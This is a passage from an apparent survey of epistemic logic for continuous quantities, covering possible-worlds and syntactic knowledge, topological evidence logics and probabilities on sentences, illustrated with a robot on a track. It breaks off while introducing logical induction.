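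The stock F has to be limited because of cases like one Ding takes from information security. Someone receives an encrypted message that reads 0 and knows nothing about the original. The encrypted message is 0 in every accessible world, so the constant function that turns every message into 0 fits all of them. But the recipient has not discovered how the cipher works. Limiting F to functions that could plausibly be ciphers excludes this constant function.

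One of Ding's axioms is a form of logical omniscience for values. If an agent knows the values of the variables in C and knows a function from C to d, it also knows the value of d. The robot at the door knows the number on the display and the function "smaller prime factor", so by this axiom it knows the code. Removing the function from F does not avoid this conclusion, because the truth of Kv depends only on the code's value in the accessible worlds, and that value is still 89 in all of them.

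This logic also does not distinguish between continuous and discrete quantities. When F contains every function, Ding proves that the axioms are complete if G has at least twice as many members as there are finite sets of variables. Sixteen values are enough for three variables. For a countably infinite set of variables, the whole numbers are enough, so the same sentences are valid whether the variables stand for whole numbers or real numbers.

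*Epistemic Logic with Partial Dependency Operator* (Wang, 2019) presents a later logic in the same tradition and, for convenience, labels the possible values with natural numbers. One of its examples shows that the choice of values can matter in an application. An experimenter wants to know whether a result z depends on a setting x. The result may also depend on a random error y, which is always either 1 or 2. In the first run x and z are both 1, and in the second both are 2. The change in z might be due entirely to the error. In a third run both are 3. At least two of the three runs must have had the same error, so the difference in z between those two must come from x. This argument would fail for a continuous error, which could differ in every run, however many there were.

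Davis applies the possible-worlds approach to what agents tell one another. In his theory, the content of a message is a property of situations (possible worlds at a time), whereas other theories use a string of characters. One axiom guarantees that a speaker can say that a particular block is red or blue even if the language has no name for that block and no description that picks it out. Davis suggests that the speaker might refer to the block by pointing.

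If the axiom covers real numbers, there is a content "x = r" for every real number r. Another axiom lets a speaker who can communicate at all convey anything he knows. An agent that knew x exactly could then convey its value in a single message, although only countably many messages can be written down. Pointing would not convey the exact value, because a finger picks out a region. Davis's theory has a separate difficulty with continuous time, for which he could prove it consistent only in special cases.

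### Repairing the syntactic theory

The most direct repair is to add a name for every real number, along with sentences of the form "x = r". Each value then has its own sentence, and each set of values has a theory that denies "x = r" for every r outside the set. For example, the theory for the set of rational numbers denies "x = r" for every irrational r.

However, the names cannot all be finite strings from a finite alphabet. The language needs uncountably many basic symbols, and an agent that used it would have to tell them apart. If the symbols were marks at different places on a ruler, reading one exactly would be as hard as measuring x exactly. David Lewis considered an extreme case, a language in which everything is its own name. He called it Lagadonian, after the place in *Gulliver's Travels* where scholars propose carrying objects around instead of speaking. Such a language is harmless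 in a mathematical proof, because nobody has to read it, but it doesn't explain how the robot could store a position.

A more modest version names only the numbers that a program can compute to any number of digits, such as √2 and π, and uses the program as the name. But there are only countably many programs, so most real numbers still have no name. There is also no general method for deciding whether two programs compute the same number, so an agent might hold both "x = m" and "x = n" without being able to find out that m = n.

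A second repair is to quantify into K by putting "there is a number r such that" in front of K(x = r). This gives a finite sentence with the same meaning as Kv(x). The repair works on the possible-worlds theory but not on the syntactic theory, where K applies to sentences on a list, because "x = r" is not a sentence when r stands for a number without a name.

A syntactic theorist could interpret the formula to mean that "x = n" is on the list for some name n. This again limits the theory to countably many values. The theorist must also restrict the names, since otherwise the robot would know where it was just by storing "x = the robot's position". Alternatively, the list could pair formulas with actual numbers, such as "x = r" with the number r itself. This covers every value, but the items on the list are no longer strings, so the theory loses its main advantage of describing what the agent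 has in memory.

Infinitely long sentences are a third option. Chalmers (2011), in *The Nature of Epistemic Space*, describes knowledge in terms of "scenarios", which are maximally specific ways things might be. He considers the principle that every scenario has a sentence that singles it out, and notes that this will require infinitely long sentences. For x, one could join all the sentences in the theory for √2 with "and". An infinite "or" over all the fractions would define "x is rational".

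Sentences of countably infinite length still cannot define every set of values. There are only continuum many of them, and they define only Borel sets, the sets that probability theory usually works with. Defining every set would require uncountably long sentences. Infinitary languages also make proof harder. The list that put x infinitely close to 0 can be joined into a single sentence, which is contradictory even though every finite part of it is consistent. Proving the contradiction requires a rule with infinitely many premises, like the one Ågotnes and Walicki used. An agent also cannot finish reading such a sentence. It could store a finite rule for generating one, but there are only countably many such rules, too few to cover all the sentences.

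Chalmers does not insist on the principle, and says that his framework gives acceptable results without it. For real numbers, it is often enough to meet a weaker condition, that for any two numbers some sentence is true at one and false at the other. The fraction language meets this condition because there is a fraction between any two real numbers, although none of its sentences singles out √2. Countably many sentences can therefore separate continuum many worlds, even if they single out none of them.

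Finally, the robot can use a finite approximation. With a k-bit sensor, it stores one of 2ᵏ sentences, and each extra bit halves the length of the interval. Fractions are precise enough for most scientific work, and a law such as "y = x × x" can cover all real numbers without naming any. But the robot never knows exactly where it is. Small errors can also add up, so a robot that knows the length of each of 1,000 moves to within a millimetre may know the total distance only to within a metre. And if the robot has to do one thing when x is below √2 and another when it is not, it cannot work out which to do from an interval with √2 in its interior, however short the interval is.

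Of these repairs, approximation best describes what the robot stores, since it is the only one that fits in a finite memory and still applies wherever the robot is. It is less suitable for the theorist's own language, because the theorist must be able to refer to the exact position that a sensor reading approximates in order to say that the reading is accurate.

### Worlds built from sentences

Some philosophers have tried to reduce possible worlds to language to avoid explaining what else a possible world could be. Bricker (1987), in *Reducing Possible Worlds to Language*, argues that the usual proposals fail because there are more possible worlds than linguistic entities to represent them.

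This might happen if every point on the track were either black or white, in any pattern. Each set of black points gives a different pattern, so there are more than continuum many patterns, but a countable language has at most continuum many maximal consistent sets of sentences. At least two different patterns must therefore make exactly the same sentences true, whereas sentences could distinguish any two positions of the robot.

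Building worlds from sentences works better if the worlds have to settle only what a given language can express. Aumann did this in *Interactive epistemology I*, using a countable language with a knowledge operator for each person, such as K₁ and K₂ for two people. Each world is a maximal consistent set of sentences, where consistency includes the S5 laws of knowledge, and a sentence is true at a world if it belongs to that set. Person 1 cannot tell two worlds apart if they contain exactly the same sentences beginning with K₁. This divides the worlds into person 1's cells, as in Aumann's original theory, and K₂ determines person 2's cells in the same way.

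The construction works only if K₁φ belongs to a world exactly when φ is true throughout person 1's cell. One direction is easy to prove. If K₁φ belongs to a world, it belongs to every world in the cell, and since whatever a person knows is true, φ belongs to every world in the cell too.

For the other half, suppose that K₁φ does not belong to a world Γ. Collect all the sentences in Γ of the form K₁ψ or ¬K₁ψ, and add ¬φ. If this collection were inconsistent, finitely many of the sentences taken from Γ would imply φ. By the laws of introspection, person 1 knows all of those sentences, so person 1 would also know φ, and K₁φ would belong to Γ, contradicting the assumption. The collection is therefore consistent and extends to a maximal consistent set, which is a world in the same cell where φ is false.

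This supports Aumann's earlier claim that a full description of a world already includes how each person gets information. Here one can read the partitions off the sentences, so they are not an additional assumption.

However, the construction can lose information. Any model has a natural map into this space, which takes each world to the set of sentences true there. Simon, citing work by Fagin and others, points out that two worlds can have the same image even though an agent's knowledge differs between them. For example, suppose that x is 1/2, and that one robot has ruled out every irrational value of x while another has ruled out nothing. Only the first robot knows that x is rational. But any sentence of the fraction language that is true at every rational number is true at every real number, so the two robots know the same sentences. Adding K to the language does not help, because the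 same sentences about knowledge are true of both robots. The construction therefore represents both situations by a single world.

### Two agents and one fact

Aumann's space can be uncountable even if no sentence in the language is about a continuous quantity. With one person and one fact X, there are only four worlds, because X is either true or false and the person either knows which or does not. With two people, worlds can also differ in what each person knows about the other's knowledge, and so on without end.

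Each world is a set of sentences from a countable language, so there are at most continuum many worlds. Aumann showed in unpublished lecture notes that there can be exactly that many, but his construction was complicated. *"Knowing Whether," "Knowing That," and The Cardinality of State Spaces* (Hart, Heifetz and Samet, 1996) gives a much simpler one.

They first explain why an obvious argument fails. The argument builds an infinite list of sentences, starting with X. The second sentence is either "person 1 knows X" or its negation. The third is either "person 2 knows that" or its negation, where "that" is the second sentence. The list continues this way forever, alternating between the two people. Each step has two choices, so there are continuum many lists. But some of the lists are inconsistent, and the inconsistency can appear as early as the fifth sentence.

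Hart and colleagues illustrate it with a story about Adam and Eve, who are waiting for a phone call from Godot. Godot calls while only Adam is at home. Adam leaves a message about it on Eve's answering machine, which she does not check. The first four sentences are then true:

1. Godot has called.
2. Adam knows that Godot has called.
3. Eve does not know that Adam knows this.
4. Adam does not know that sentence 3 is true, because Eve might have checked her machine.

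The fifth sentence is that Eve knows the fourth. Suppose a Mr Beckett tells her that the fourth is true. If Adam had not received the call, he would have known that she could not know he had. So Eve can work out that he did receive it, and the third sentence becomes false. Hart and colleagues did not know whether there are still continuum many lists after all the inconsistent ones are removed.

They solved this by replacing "knows that" with "knows whether". A person knows whether X if they know that X is true or know that it is false. This can hold whether X is true or false, so each new sentence in the list is independent of the earlier ones.

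To prove this, they describe each world by two infinite sequences of 0s and 1s, a₀a₁a₂… and b₀b₁b₂…, which must begin with the same digit. The first few digits have these meanings:

| Digit | What it means if the digit is 1 |
|---|---|
| a₀ and b₀ | X is true |
| a₁ | Person 1 knows whether X is true |
| b₁ | Person 2 knows whether X is true |
| a₂ | Person 1 knows whether b₁ is 1 |
| b₂ | Person 2 knows whether a₁ is 1 |

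To give the digits these meanings, let person 1 learn a₁, a₂, a₃ and so on, and also learn bₖ₋₁ whenever aₖ is 1. If aₖ is 1, bₖ₋₁ is the same in every world that person 1 cannot rule out, so person 1 knows it. If aₖ is 0, changing bₖ₋₁ produces a world that person 1 cannot tell from the actual one, so person 1 does not know bₖ₋₁. (Changing b₀ also means changing a₀, which person 1 does not learn directly.) Person 2's information works the same way with the sequences exchanged.

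There are continuum many pairs of sequences. Any two pairs differ in some digit, and a finite sentence about whether one agent knows whether another knows something expresses that difference, so no two worlds contain the same sentences.

Hart and colleagues compare these worlds to the points of physical space, which we also cannot name one by one. They conclude that we should be careful about saying that agents "know the model" they are in, since this cannot mean that the agents can talk about every world in it.

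The fact X could be as simple as whether the door's code is 89, so a theorist cannot avoid uncountably many worlds just by replacing continuous quantities with whole numbers. The practical importance of the result is less clear. Two of these worlds may differ only after the first 20 digits of both sequences, and any sentence that distinguishes them has at least 20 layers of "knows whether". It is hard to think of a situation where either person would behave differently because of that difference.

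## What finite measurement can establish

One of the two robots at x = 1/2 had ruled out every irrational value of x, and the other had ruled out nothing. The possible-worlds theory allows both states of knowledge, but no instrument could have produced the first robot's knowledge. A measurement with any error leaves an interval of possible values, and every interval contains both rational and irrational numbers. Some logicians have therefore kept possible worlds but restricted which sets of worlds can serve as evidence.

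### Verifiable and refutable propositions

Suppose the robot is on the track without ends and has a sensor whose error is always less than e. The robot can make e as small as it likes by spending more on the measurement, but never zero. If the reading is r, then x lies strictly between r − e and r + e. (The 8-bit sensor left intervals that included their left endpoints, but only because we assumed that it made no errors even at the exact boundary between two stretches.)

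- *x is greater than 0.* If this is true, a precise enough measurement will establish it. For x = 0.001 and e = 0.0004, the reading is above 0.0006, so the robot can rule out everything below 0.0002.
- *x is at most 0.* If this is false, the same measurement will refute it. If it is true, the robot may be unable to establish it, because when x is exactly 0, every interval around x also contains positive numbers.
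- *x equals 0.* A precise enough measurement will refute this if it is false, but no measurement can establish it if it is true.

A proposition is verifiable if, whenever it is true, some possible measurement would establish it. It is refutable if, whenever it is false, some possible measurement would show that it is false. So a proposition is refutable exactly when its negation is verifiable. The proposition "x is rational" is neither verifiable nor refutable.

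*Modal Logics of Topological Spaces* (Georgatos, 1993) gives the example of a policeman who checks cars against a speed limit of 80 km/h with a device that may be wrong by up to 1 km/h. A car is travelling at 79.5 and the device shows 79.2. The policeman knows that the speed is between 78.2 and 80.2, so he does not know whether the car is speeding. He could find out with a better device, or by measuring again and combining the results. But if the car is travelling at exactly 80, he will never know whether it is speeding.

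A set of real numbers is open if every number in it lies in some interval inside the set. The verifiable propositions about x are exactly the open sets, and the refutable ones are their complements, the closed sets. More generally, a topology on a set of worlds is a family of sets, called open, that includes the empty set and the set of all worlds. The intersection of any two open sets must be open, and so must the union of any number of them. The condition on intersections means that an agent can combine two measurements. Dabrowski, Moss and Parikh point out in *Topological Reasoning and The Logic of Knowledge* that this would be an unnatural assumption in quantum mechanics. The condition on unions holds because an agent can verify "P₁ or P₂ or P₃ …" by verifying any one of them.

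An infinite intersection of open sets need not be open. For example, the open intervals from −1/n to 1/n, for every positive integer n, have only the number 0 in common, and the set containing only 0 is not open. Sedlár (2026) notes in *Non-classical Topological Evidence Logic* that an observer usually cannot make infinitely many observations and combine them.

The open sets depend on the instruments. In one of Sedlár's examples, a temperature sensor with whole-number outputs can verify only that the temperature is at least some whole number. With this sensor, "at least 20 degrees" is verifiable but "at least 20.5 degrees" is not, because at 20.7 degrees the sensor can establish only that the temperature is at least 20.

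### The interior of a proposition

A proposition that is not verifiable everywhere may still be verifiable in some worlds. The interior of a proposition P is the set of worlds where this is so:

Int(P) = the set of worlds x such that x ∈ U and U ⊆ P for some open set U.

A point x is in the interior of P when some possible observation is true at x and entails P. The interior of "x is at most 0" is "x is less than 0", and the interiors of "x equals 0" and "x is rational" are empty. For the temperature sensor, the interior of "at least 20.5 degrees" is "at least 21 degrees".

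In *Logic and Topology for Knowledge, Knowability, and Belief*, Bjorndahl and Özgün (2016) use the interior to separate what an agent knows from what it could come to know. If you measure your height as 5 feet 10 inches, give or take an inch, you know that you are less than 6 feet tall. If the reading is 5 feet 11.5 inches and you are just under 6 feet, you do not yet know that you are less than 6 feet tall, but it is knowable because a more precise measurement would establish it.

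Reading the interior as "knowable" can be wrong when the proposition is itself about knowledge. The robot can never know "x is positive and the robot does not know it", because learning the first half makes the second half false. Yet Bjorndahl and Özgün's operator can classify this proposition as knowable. They suggest a more careful reading, in which the agent could come to know what the sentence had expressed before the agent learned it.

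### Knowledge and effort

Lawrence Moss and Rohit Parikh introduced subset space logic in 1992 to describe an agent that can measure more precisely by making more effort. Dabrowski, Moss and Parikh later gave a full account of it. Sentences are true or false at a pair (x, U), where x is the actual world and U is an available set that contains x. U represents what the agent's measurements have left open so far. The logic has two operators:

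- Kφ is true at (x, U) if and only if φ is true at (y, U) for every y in U.
- □φ is true at (x, U) if and only if φ is true at (x, V) for every available set V that contains x and lies inside U.

Kφ means that φ is true in every world compatible with the current evidence, and □φ means that φ stays true in the same world whatever further evidence is gathered. ◇φ, short for "not □ not φ", means that some further effort to gather evidence would make φ true.

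In an example from Dabrowski and colleagues, x is 1, the agent has narrowed it down to the interval from 0 to 3, and P is the proposition that x is between 0 and 2 inclusive. The agent does not know P, since 2.5 is still possible. But ◇KP is true, because the agent could narrow the interval to the numbers between 0.5 and 1.1. If x were exactly 2, P would still be true but ◇KP would be false.

The logic can therefore express verifiability and refutability. An atomic sentence A is verifiable if and only if "if A, then ◇KA" is true at every pair. It is refutable if and only if "if □LA, then A" is true at every pair, where LA means that the agent has not ruled A out. That is, if no amount of measuring would rule A out, then A is true.

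K obeys the laws of S5. The main axiom connecting K and □ is K□φ → □Kφ. If, at every position the robot has not ruled out, φ would stay true however much the robot measured, then the robot will know φ after any further measurement, because measuring can only rule out more positions. Dabrowski and colleagues proved that their axioms yield every sentence valid in all subset spaces, and that an algorithm can decide which sentences those are.

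These results place no restriction on the family of available sets. Georgatos added two axioms for families in which the agent can combine evidence by intersection and union, and proved the resulting system complete for topological spaces. One of the axioms is ◇□φ → □◇φ. If some measurement would make φ permanently true, then φ can still become true after any other measurement, because the agent can combine the two measurements.

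Georgatos's *Knowledge Theoretic Properties of Topological Spaces* also shows that, for any given sentence, the open sets can be sorted into finitely many classes so that, at any one world, replacing the agent's evidence with another set from the same class never changes whether the sentence is true. For "the policeman knows that the speed is at most 80", two classes are enough: the open sets that lie wholly below 80 and those that do not.

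Any sentence that is true somewhere in a topological model is therefore also true somewhere in a finite one. This makes the logic decidable, but it also means that the logic describes what measurement can establish and not the real line itself, because no single sentence of the logic can require x to be a continuous quantity.

### When some of the evidence is false

So far the agent's evidence has always been true. Baltag, Bezhanishvili and colleagues (2022), in *Justified belief, knowledge, and the topology of evidence*, drop this assumption in what is now called topological evidence logic. An agent has several pieces of evidence, each a non-empty set of worlds, and these may be false or contradict one another. The other notions are built from them:

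- *Combined evidence* is a non-empty intersection of finitely many pieces.
- An *argument* for P is a union of one or more combined pieces, each of which entails P. Arguments are the non-empty open sets inside P.
- A *justification* for P is an argument for P that is consistent with all the combined evidence. In topology, an open set that overlaps every non-empty open set is called dense, so a justification is a dense open set inside P.

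The agent believes P if it has a justification for P. It knows P if it has a true justification for P, meaning one whose dense open set contains the actual world.

The quarters of the original one-metre track are numbered 1 to 4, and the robot is in quarter 1. Its camera indicates quarter 1 or 2, which is correct. Its wheel counter indicates quarter 2 or 3, which is wrong because a wheel has slipped. Combining the two gives quarter 2. The non-empty open sets are {2}, {1, 2}, {2, 3}, {1, 2, 3} and the whole track. They all contain quarter 2, so any two of them overlap and each is dense.

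The robot therefore believes, falsely, that it is in quarter 2. But it knows that it is in the left half of the track, because {1, 2} is a dense open set that contains the true quarter. If the robot had the same evidence in quarter 4, with both instruments wrong, it would have a justified true belief that it was not in quarter 1. But it would not know this, because the only dense open set that contains quarter 4 is the whole track.

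New evidence can destroy knowledge even when the evidence is true. Suppose the robot is back in quarter 1 and notices that the floor is dark, as it is only in quarters 1 and 3. Together with the reading from the faulty wheel counter, this is an argument for quarter 3. The set {1, 2} does not overlap {3}, so it is no longer dense, and the robot stops believing that it is in the left half. Baltag and colleagues accept this consequence, since they require knowledge to survive only new evidence that is not misleading. They also define infallible knowledge, which covers only what is true in every world compatible with the agent's hard information. In the example, the robot infallibly knows little more than that it is on the track.

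*Virtual Group Knowledge and Group Belief in Topological Evidence Models (Extended Version)* (2025) restates the definition by showing that knowledge of P is again an interior, but in a topology where every non-empty open set is dense. With several agents, these sets are dense within each agent's hard information. The agent knows P when P is verifiable from evidence that no other evidence contradicts.

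Density is a weak requirement when the open sets are all the observations somebody could make, instead of the few an agent has made. Baltag and colleagues describe belief as truth in "almost all" worlds, in a topological sense that has little to do with probability. If we list the fractions between 0 and 1 and put an open interval of length 0.01/2ⁿ around the nth, the union of these intervals is open, and it is dense because every interval on the track contains a fraction. Yet its total length is at most 0.01, or one per cent of the track. If every interval counted as evidence, the robot would be justified in believing that it was in this set.

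Goodman and Salow's *Knowledge from Probability* (2021) avoids this result by defining knowledge and belief in terms of probability, so that an agent believes only what is highly probable. The definitions also cover instruments with random noise. Agents in this theory still know everything that follows from what they know.

### What an observation costs

None of these models limits the resources an agent can use for measuring. *Knowledge on a Budget* (Majer, Manoorkar and colleagues, 2026) attaches costs to open sets. In its first example, a device outputs a stream of 0s and 1s, and an agent that watches for n steps sees the first n digits. The cost of evidence is the length of the shortest observation that provides it. If the stream begins 0001, verifying that it contains a 1 takes four steps, so an agent with a budget of three cannot do it. If the stream never contains a 1, no budget is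 enough to establish that.

Majer and colleagues define knowledge with two budgets, one for finding true evidence for P and the other for finding evidence against it. The agent knows P if it can obtain, within the first budget, true evidence for P that is consistent with everything it could observe within the second. Suppose the stream begins 011, P is "the second digit is 1", and noise makes it possible to observe 000 by mistake. Observing 01 takes two steps, and observing 000 takes three. With two steps in each budget, the agent knows P. If the second budget rises to three, the agent no longer knows P, because it could then observe 000, which contradicts all the evidence for P.

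Limited resources can also prevent an agent from combining evidence. This does not happen with the stream, because the longer of two correct observations includes the shorter. But Majer and colleagues also consider a robot that explores a network of paths, where separate trips draw on the same battery. If the battery lasts for 10 metres and two rooms are each 6 metres away in opposite directions, the robot can check either room but not both.

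### Basic observations and sentences

Each of the robot's measurements leaves an interval of possible values, and intervals with fractions as endpoints are precise enough for any purpose. There are only countably many such intervals, and every open set of real numbers is a union of some of them. *ToL*, notes from a class by the philosopher Kevin Kelly, requires in general that the possible states of information form a countable family, partly because it is hard to imagine finite beings interacting with an uncountable family.

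These basic observations are like sentences in that each can be given a finite name, which a robot can store. An open set corresponds to an infinite "or" of basic observations, and the robot needs to make only one of them to verify it. An exact position corresponds to an infinite "and", like the theory that defines √2. That theory describes the limit of an endless series of measurements, and the robot could know each finite part of the series. There are only continuum many open sets, as there are theories.

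In these models, a basic observation is a set of worlds, so two sentences that are true in the same worlds describe the same observation. The models therefore restrict what an agent can learn about x much more than what it can deduce.

### Which parts of logical omniscience survive

The table compares K in subset space logic, the interior, knowledge in topological evidence logic, and the interior restricted to evidence the agent has the resources to obtain.

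| Law | K | Interior | Evidence logic | Interior on a budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| If P entails Q, the operator applies to Q whenever it applies to P | Holds | Holds | Holds | Holds |
| If it applies to P and to Q, it applies to "P and Q" | Holds | Holds | Holds | Can fail |
| It applies to every logical truth | Holds | Holds | Holds | Can fail |
| If it applies to P, it applies to the proposition that it does | Holds | Holds | Holds | Can fail |
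| If it does not apply to P, it applies to the proposition that it does not | Holds | Can fail | Can fail | Can fail |

A budget therefore removes several laws but not the first, which causes the problem in the door example. The robot needs no more measurement to establish that the code is 89 than to establish what the display reads and how the lock works.

Majer and colleagues deliberately allow logical truths to have a cost, citing hard mathematical proofs as a reason. But every logical truth is the same proposition, so in any given world a hard theorem costs exactly as much as "2 + 2 = 4". By the first law, it also costs no more than the least costly observation, so an agent with enough resources to observe one digit of the stream has enough for every theorem.

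Georgatos asks whether his framework suffers from logical omniscience and answers, "Only in part." He suggests treating deduction as another kind of effort, so that an agent moves to a smaller set of worlds when it works something out. Dabrowski and colleagues give the example of computing a function f. After 10 steps, we may know that f(0) = 1 and f(1) = 2, and only after 20 steps discover that f(2) = 7. Georgatos's suggestion can handle this example if we do not know which program is running, because f(2) then differs between possible worlds. But if we know the program, f(2) is 7 in every world we have not ruled out, so we count as knowing it before the first step. Treating the computation as effort would then require impossible worlds.

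Sedlár instead changes the logic, developing versions of topological evidence logic with weaker, non-classical rules. This avoids some unwanted principles, such as that an agent with inconsistent beliefs believes everything. But the agent still knows whatever follows by the weaker rules, and the intuitionistic version's rules are strong enough for the robot's division.

Baltag and colleagues acknowledge that their agents are logically omniscient and list several possible remedies. Besides awareness and topics, they suggest that an agent might know a proposition only if it is itself one of the agent's pieces of evidence, not merely a consequence of one. The robot would then not know the code, because "the code is 89" is weaker than its evidence, since it would also be true if the display read 8,989 (89 × 101). But the robot would also not know that the number on the display is odd, which anyone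 can see from the last digit. And it would still know that the number is 89 × 97, because that is the same proposition as "the number is 8,633".

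## Probabilities over worlds and over sentences

A robot whose sensor makes random errors cannot rule out positions with certainty, but it can treat some as more probable than others. Degrees of belief, like knowledge, can be defined over sets of worlds or over sentences, and most of the earlier difficulties apply to them too.

A probability measure assigns a number from 0 to 1 to each of certain sets of worlds, called measurable sets, and assigns 1 to the set of all worlds. It must also be countably additive, which means that if A₁, A₂, A₃, … are measurable and no two of them overlap, the probability of their union is the sum of their probabilities. A finitely additive measure has to satisfy this only for finite collections of sets.

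As in awareness structures, a probability measure over worlds gives every logical truth probability 1 and gives logically equivalent sentences the same probability. In *Logical Induction*, Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2016) give the example of the sentence that the 87,653rd digit of π is a 7. If this is true, it is true in every world, and an agent must be as sure of it as of 1 + 1 = 2. They also contrast two reasons an agent may be unsure what a computer with a known program will output. The agent may not have seen the coin toss that determined the input, or may not have had time to work out what the program does. A measure over worlds can represent uncertainty about the coin toss but not about the calculation.

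The traditional argument for the laws of probability is that an agent who breaks them will accept a Dutch book, a set of bets that is certain to lose money. Suppose the robot at the door thinks the 24 candidate codes are equally likely. It would then sell a ticket that pays $1 if the code is 89 for about 4 cents. A bookmaker who has factored 8,633 can buy the ticket and be sure of a 96-cent profit. The philosopher Ellery Eells observed in 1990 that the bookmaker needs only to know a logical fact that the agent does not. The bet shows that the robot is missing information, but it hardly shows that the robot is irrational.

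### Sets that have no probability

Suppose the robot on the one-metre track has no idea where it is, so it gives stretches of equal length the same probability. It would be natural to require more generally that shifting a set of positions along the track leaves its probability unchanged, where anything that passes the right-hand end comes back in at the left. In 1905 the Italian mathematician Giuseppe Vitali constructed a set that cannot have a probability on these terms:

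1. Put two positions in the same class if the distance between them is a rational number. Every position then belongs to exactly one class.
2. Choose one position from each class, and let V be the set of chosen positions.
3. Shift V by each rational number from 0 up to, but not including, 1. This gives countably many sets. No two of them overlap, and together they cover the track.
4. All these sets have the same probability p. If p is 0, their probabilities add up to 0, and if p is positive, they add up to infinity. But the whole track should have probability 1.

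Step 2 gives no rule for choosing the positions. It relies on the axiom of choice, and every construction of such a set needs some form of that axiom.

One response is to give up countable additivity. Stefan Banach proved in 1923 that a finitely additive version of length can be defined for every set of real numbers. Another is to give up the even distribution, since a measure that puts all its weight on a single position assigns every set a probability of 0 or 1. Mathematicians usually keep both requirements and assign probabilities only to a chosen family of sets, such as the Borel sets.

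This restriction limits an agent very little. The possible-worlds theory does allow a robot to know that it is in V and have no degree of belief that it is, but the sets that measurements can verify are open, and all open sets are measurable. Every set that a theory in the fraction language defines is also measurable, because it is the intersection of countably many finite unions of intervals.

Sets of probability 0 cause trouble more often. With a uniform distribution, each position has probability 0, and so does the set of rational positions, because it is countable. A robot at x = 1/2 therefore gives probability 1 to the false claim "x is irrational". So a claim can have probability 1 without being true in every world the agent has not ruled out, and probability 1 is not enough for knowledge.

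### From sentences to complete theories

One can also assign probabilities to sentences directly, as the logicians Jerzy Łoś and Haim Gaifman did in 1955 and 1964. Let Γ be a set of axioms. An assignment P is coherent if it meets three conditions:

- If Γ proves φ, then P(φ) = 1.
- If Γ proves "not φ", then P(φ) = 0.
- If Γ proves that φ and ψ are not both true, then P(φ or ψ) = P(φ) + P(ψ).

No sentence of the fraction language defines Vitali's set, so a coherent assignment in that language never has to give it a probability. The agent is still logically omniscient, because the first condition covers every theorem, however long its proof.

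Gaifman showed that a coherent assignment determines a countably additive measure on the complete theories that contain Γ (its maximal consistent extensions). The probability of φ is the measure of the set of complete theories that contain φ. The measure is countably additive because proofs are finite. Suppose the complete theories containing φ divide into infinitely many non-overlapping sets: those containing φ₁, those containing φ₂, and so on. Then φ is inconsistent with the infinite list "not φ₁", "not φ₂", …. A proof of this inconsistency uses only finitely many sentences from the list, so finitely many of the φᵢ already cover all the theories containing φ, and the remaining φᵢ are in no complete theory. The infinite sum is therefore a finite sum with zeros added, and the third condition applies. A standard theorem then extends the measure from the sets defined by single sentences to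 all sets built from them by countable unions and complements.

If worlds are complete theories, a coherent agent's probabilities on sentences carry the same information as its probabilities on worlds. The two can carry different information when each world is supposed to contain a real number.

### A coherent assignment that fits no real number

Suppose the robot gives probability 1 to "x is positive and less than 1/n" for every n. No real number satisfies all these sentences, though they are consistent. The robot's probabilities can even be coherent. For example, it could give probability 1 to every sentence in a maximal consistent set that contains them, and probability 0 to all other sentences. This set is a complete theory, and the measure on complete theories puts all its weight on it.

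No countably additive measure on the real numbers agrees with the robot's probabilities. If one did, the set of numbers not between 0 and 1/n would have probability 0 for each n. Every real number belongs to at least one of these sets, so the set of all real numbers would be a countable union of sets of probability 0, and would have probability 0 instead of 1. A finitely additive measure can agree with the robot's probabilities, since the argument depends on a union of infinitely many sets.

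In terms of bets, the robot is willing to promise, for nothing in return, to pay 1/2ⁿ dollars if x is not between 0 and 1/n. If it makes finitely many of these promises, it pays nothing at some positions. If it makes all of them, it loses money at every position, though never more than $1.

Excluding such assignments requires a condition on limits. P(x < q) must be the limit of P(x < r) as r rises towards q, and as n grows, P(x ≥ 1/n) must approach P(x > 0) and the probability that x is between −n and n must approach 1. The complete theories that match no real number then have weight 0, because each one's weight is the gap between a probability and its limit, and there are only countably many of them. The remaining theories correspond one to one with the real numbers, so the assignment determines a countably additive measure on the real line.

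Gaifman proposed a similar condition for objects with names. In arithmetic, the probability that some number has a property must be the limit, as n grows, of the probability that 0 has it, or 1 has it, … or n has it. *Probabilities on Sentences in an Expressive Logic* (2012) extends this to functions: the probability that two functions are equal must be the greatest lower bound of the probabilities that they agree on finite lists of arguments. *At the Edge of Putnam's Program* (2026), which studies the limits of computable inductive logics, motivates Gaifman's condition by assuming a fixed domain of objects. A finite sentence cannot mention infinitely many constants, so a limit of longer and longer sentences is a natural choice.

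A computable method for improving one's probabilities can approach coherence or satisfy Gaifman's condition, but not both. Suppose a coherent assignment satisfies the condition and gives probability 1 to the axioms of Peano arithmetic, the standard axioms for the whole numbers. It must then give probability 1 to every true sentence of arithmetic, because it gives no probability to theories with extra, infinitely large numbers. No program can calculate which sentences are true, even if it may revise its answer any finite number of times.

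### Agents who have not drawn every inference

The statistician Leonard Savage saw that the theory unreasonably requires a person betting on a remote digit of π to compute that digit, even if the computation costs more than the prize. The philosopher Ian Hacking took up this objection in *Slightly more realistic personal probability* (1967). He proposed replacing logical truth in the laws of probability with what the agent knows. A sentence must have probability 1 if the agent knows that it is true. If the agent knows that two sentences cannot both be true, the probability that one or the other is true must equal the sum of their probabilities.

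At the door, a robot that has tried 2 must give "the code is 2" probability 0, but it can still think the code might be 83. If it knows there is only one code, it cannot give probability 0.9 to each of 83 and 89, as an agent with unrestricted impossible worlds could. A bookmaker who knows only what the robot knows can no longer be sure of a profit from bets with it.

Hacking's proposal needs a separate theory of what the agent knows. If knowledge is truth in every world that the agent has not ruled out, the ordinary laws of probability return unchanged. If knowledge is a list of sentences, the proposal faces the problem with chains of implications that led Elga and Rayo to use several probability functions. The proposal also constrains the probabilities of unsettled sentences only weakly, so the robot could give "the code is 83" a probability of 0.99 for no reason.

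Garber's *Old Evidence and Logical Omniscience in Bayesian Confirmation Theory* addresses what scientists learn from logic. Astronomers had known about an irregularity in Mercury's orbit for decades before Einstein showed in 1915 that general relativity explains it. Since the irregularity already had probability 1, observing it again could not make the theory more probable. What scientists learned in 1915 was that the theory implied the irregularity. Garber treats "the theory implies the evidence" as an atomic sentence whose truth the agent can discover. But his agents still know every truth of propositional logic, so they could open the truth-table lock without checking any rows.

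### Prices for sentences

Garrabrant and his co-authors wanted a method that gives reasonable probabilities to sentences before anyone has proved or refuted them. Their reasoner starts with poor probabilities and revises them every day. It has access to a finite list of theorems that grows over time. On day n, for example, the list might contain every theorem of Peano arithmetic that has a proof of at most n characters.

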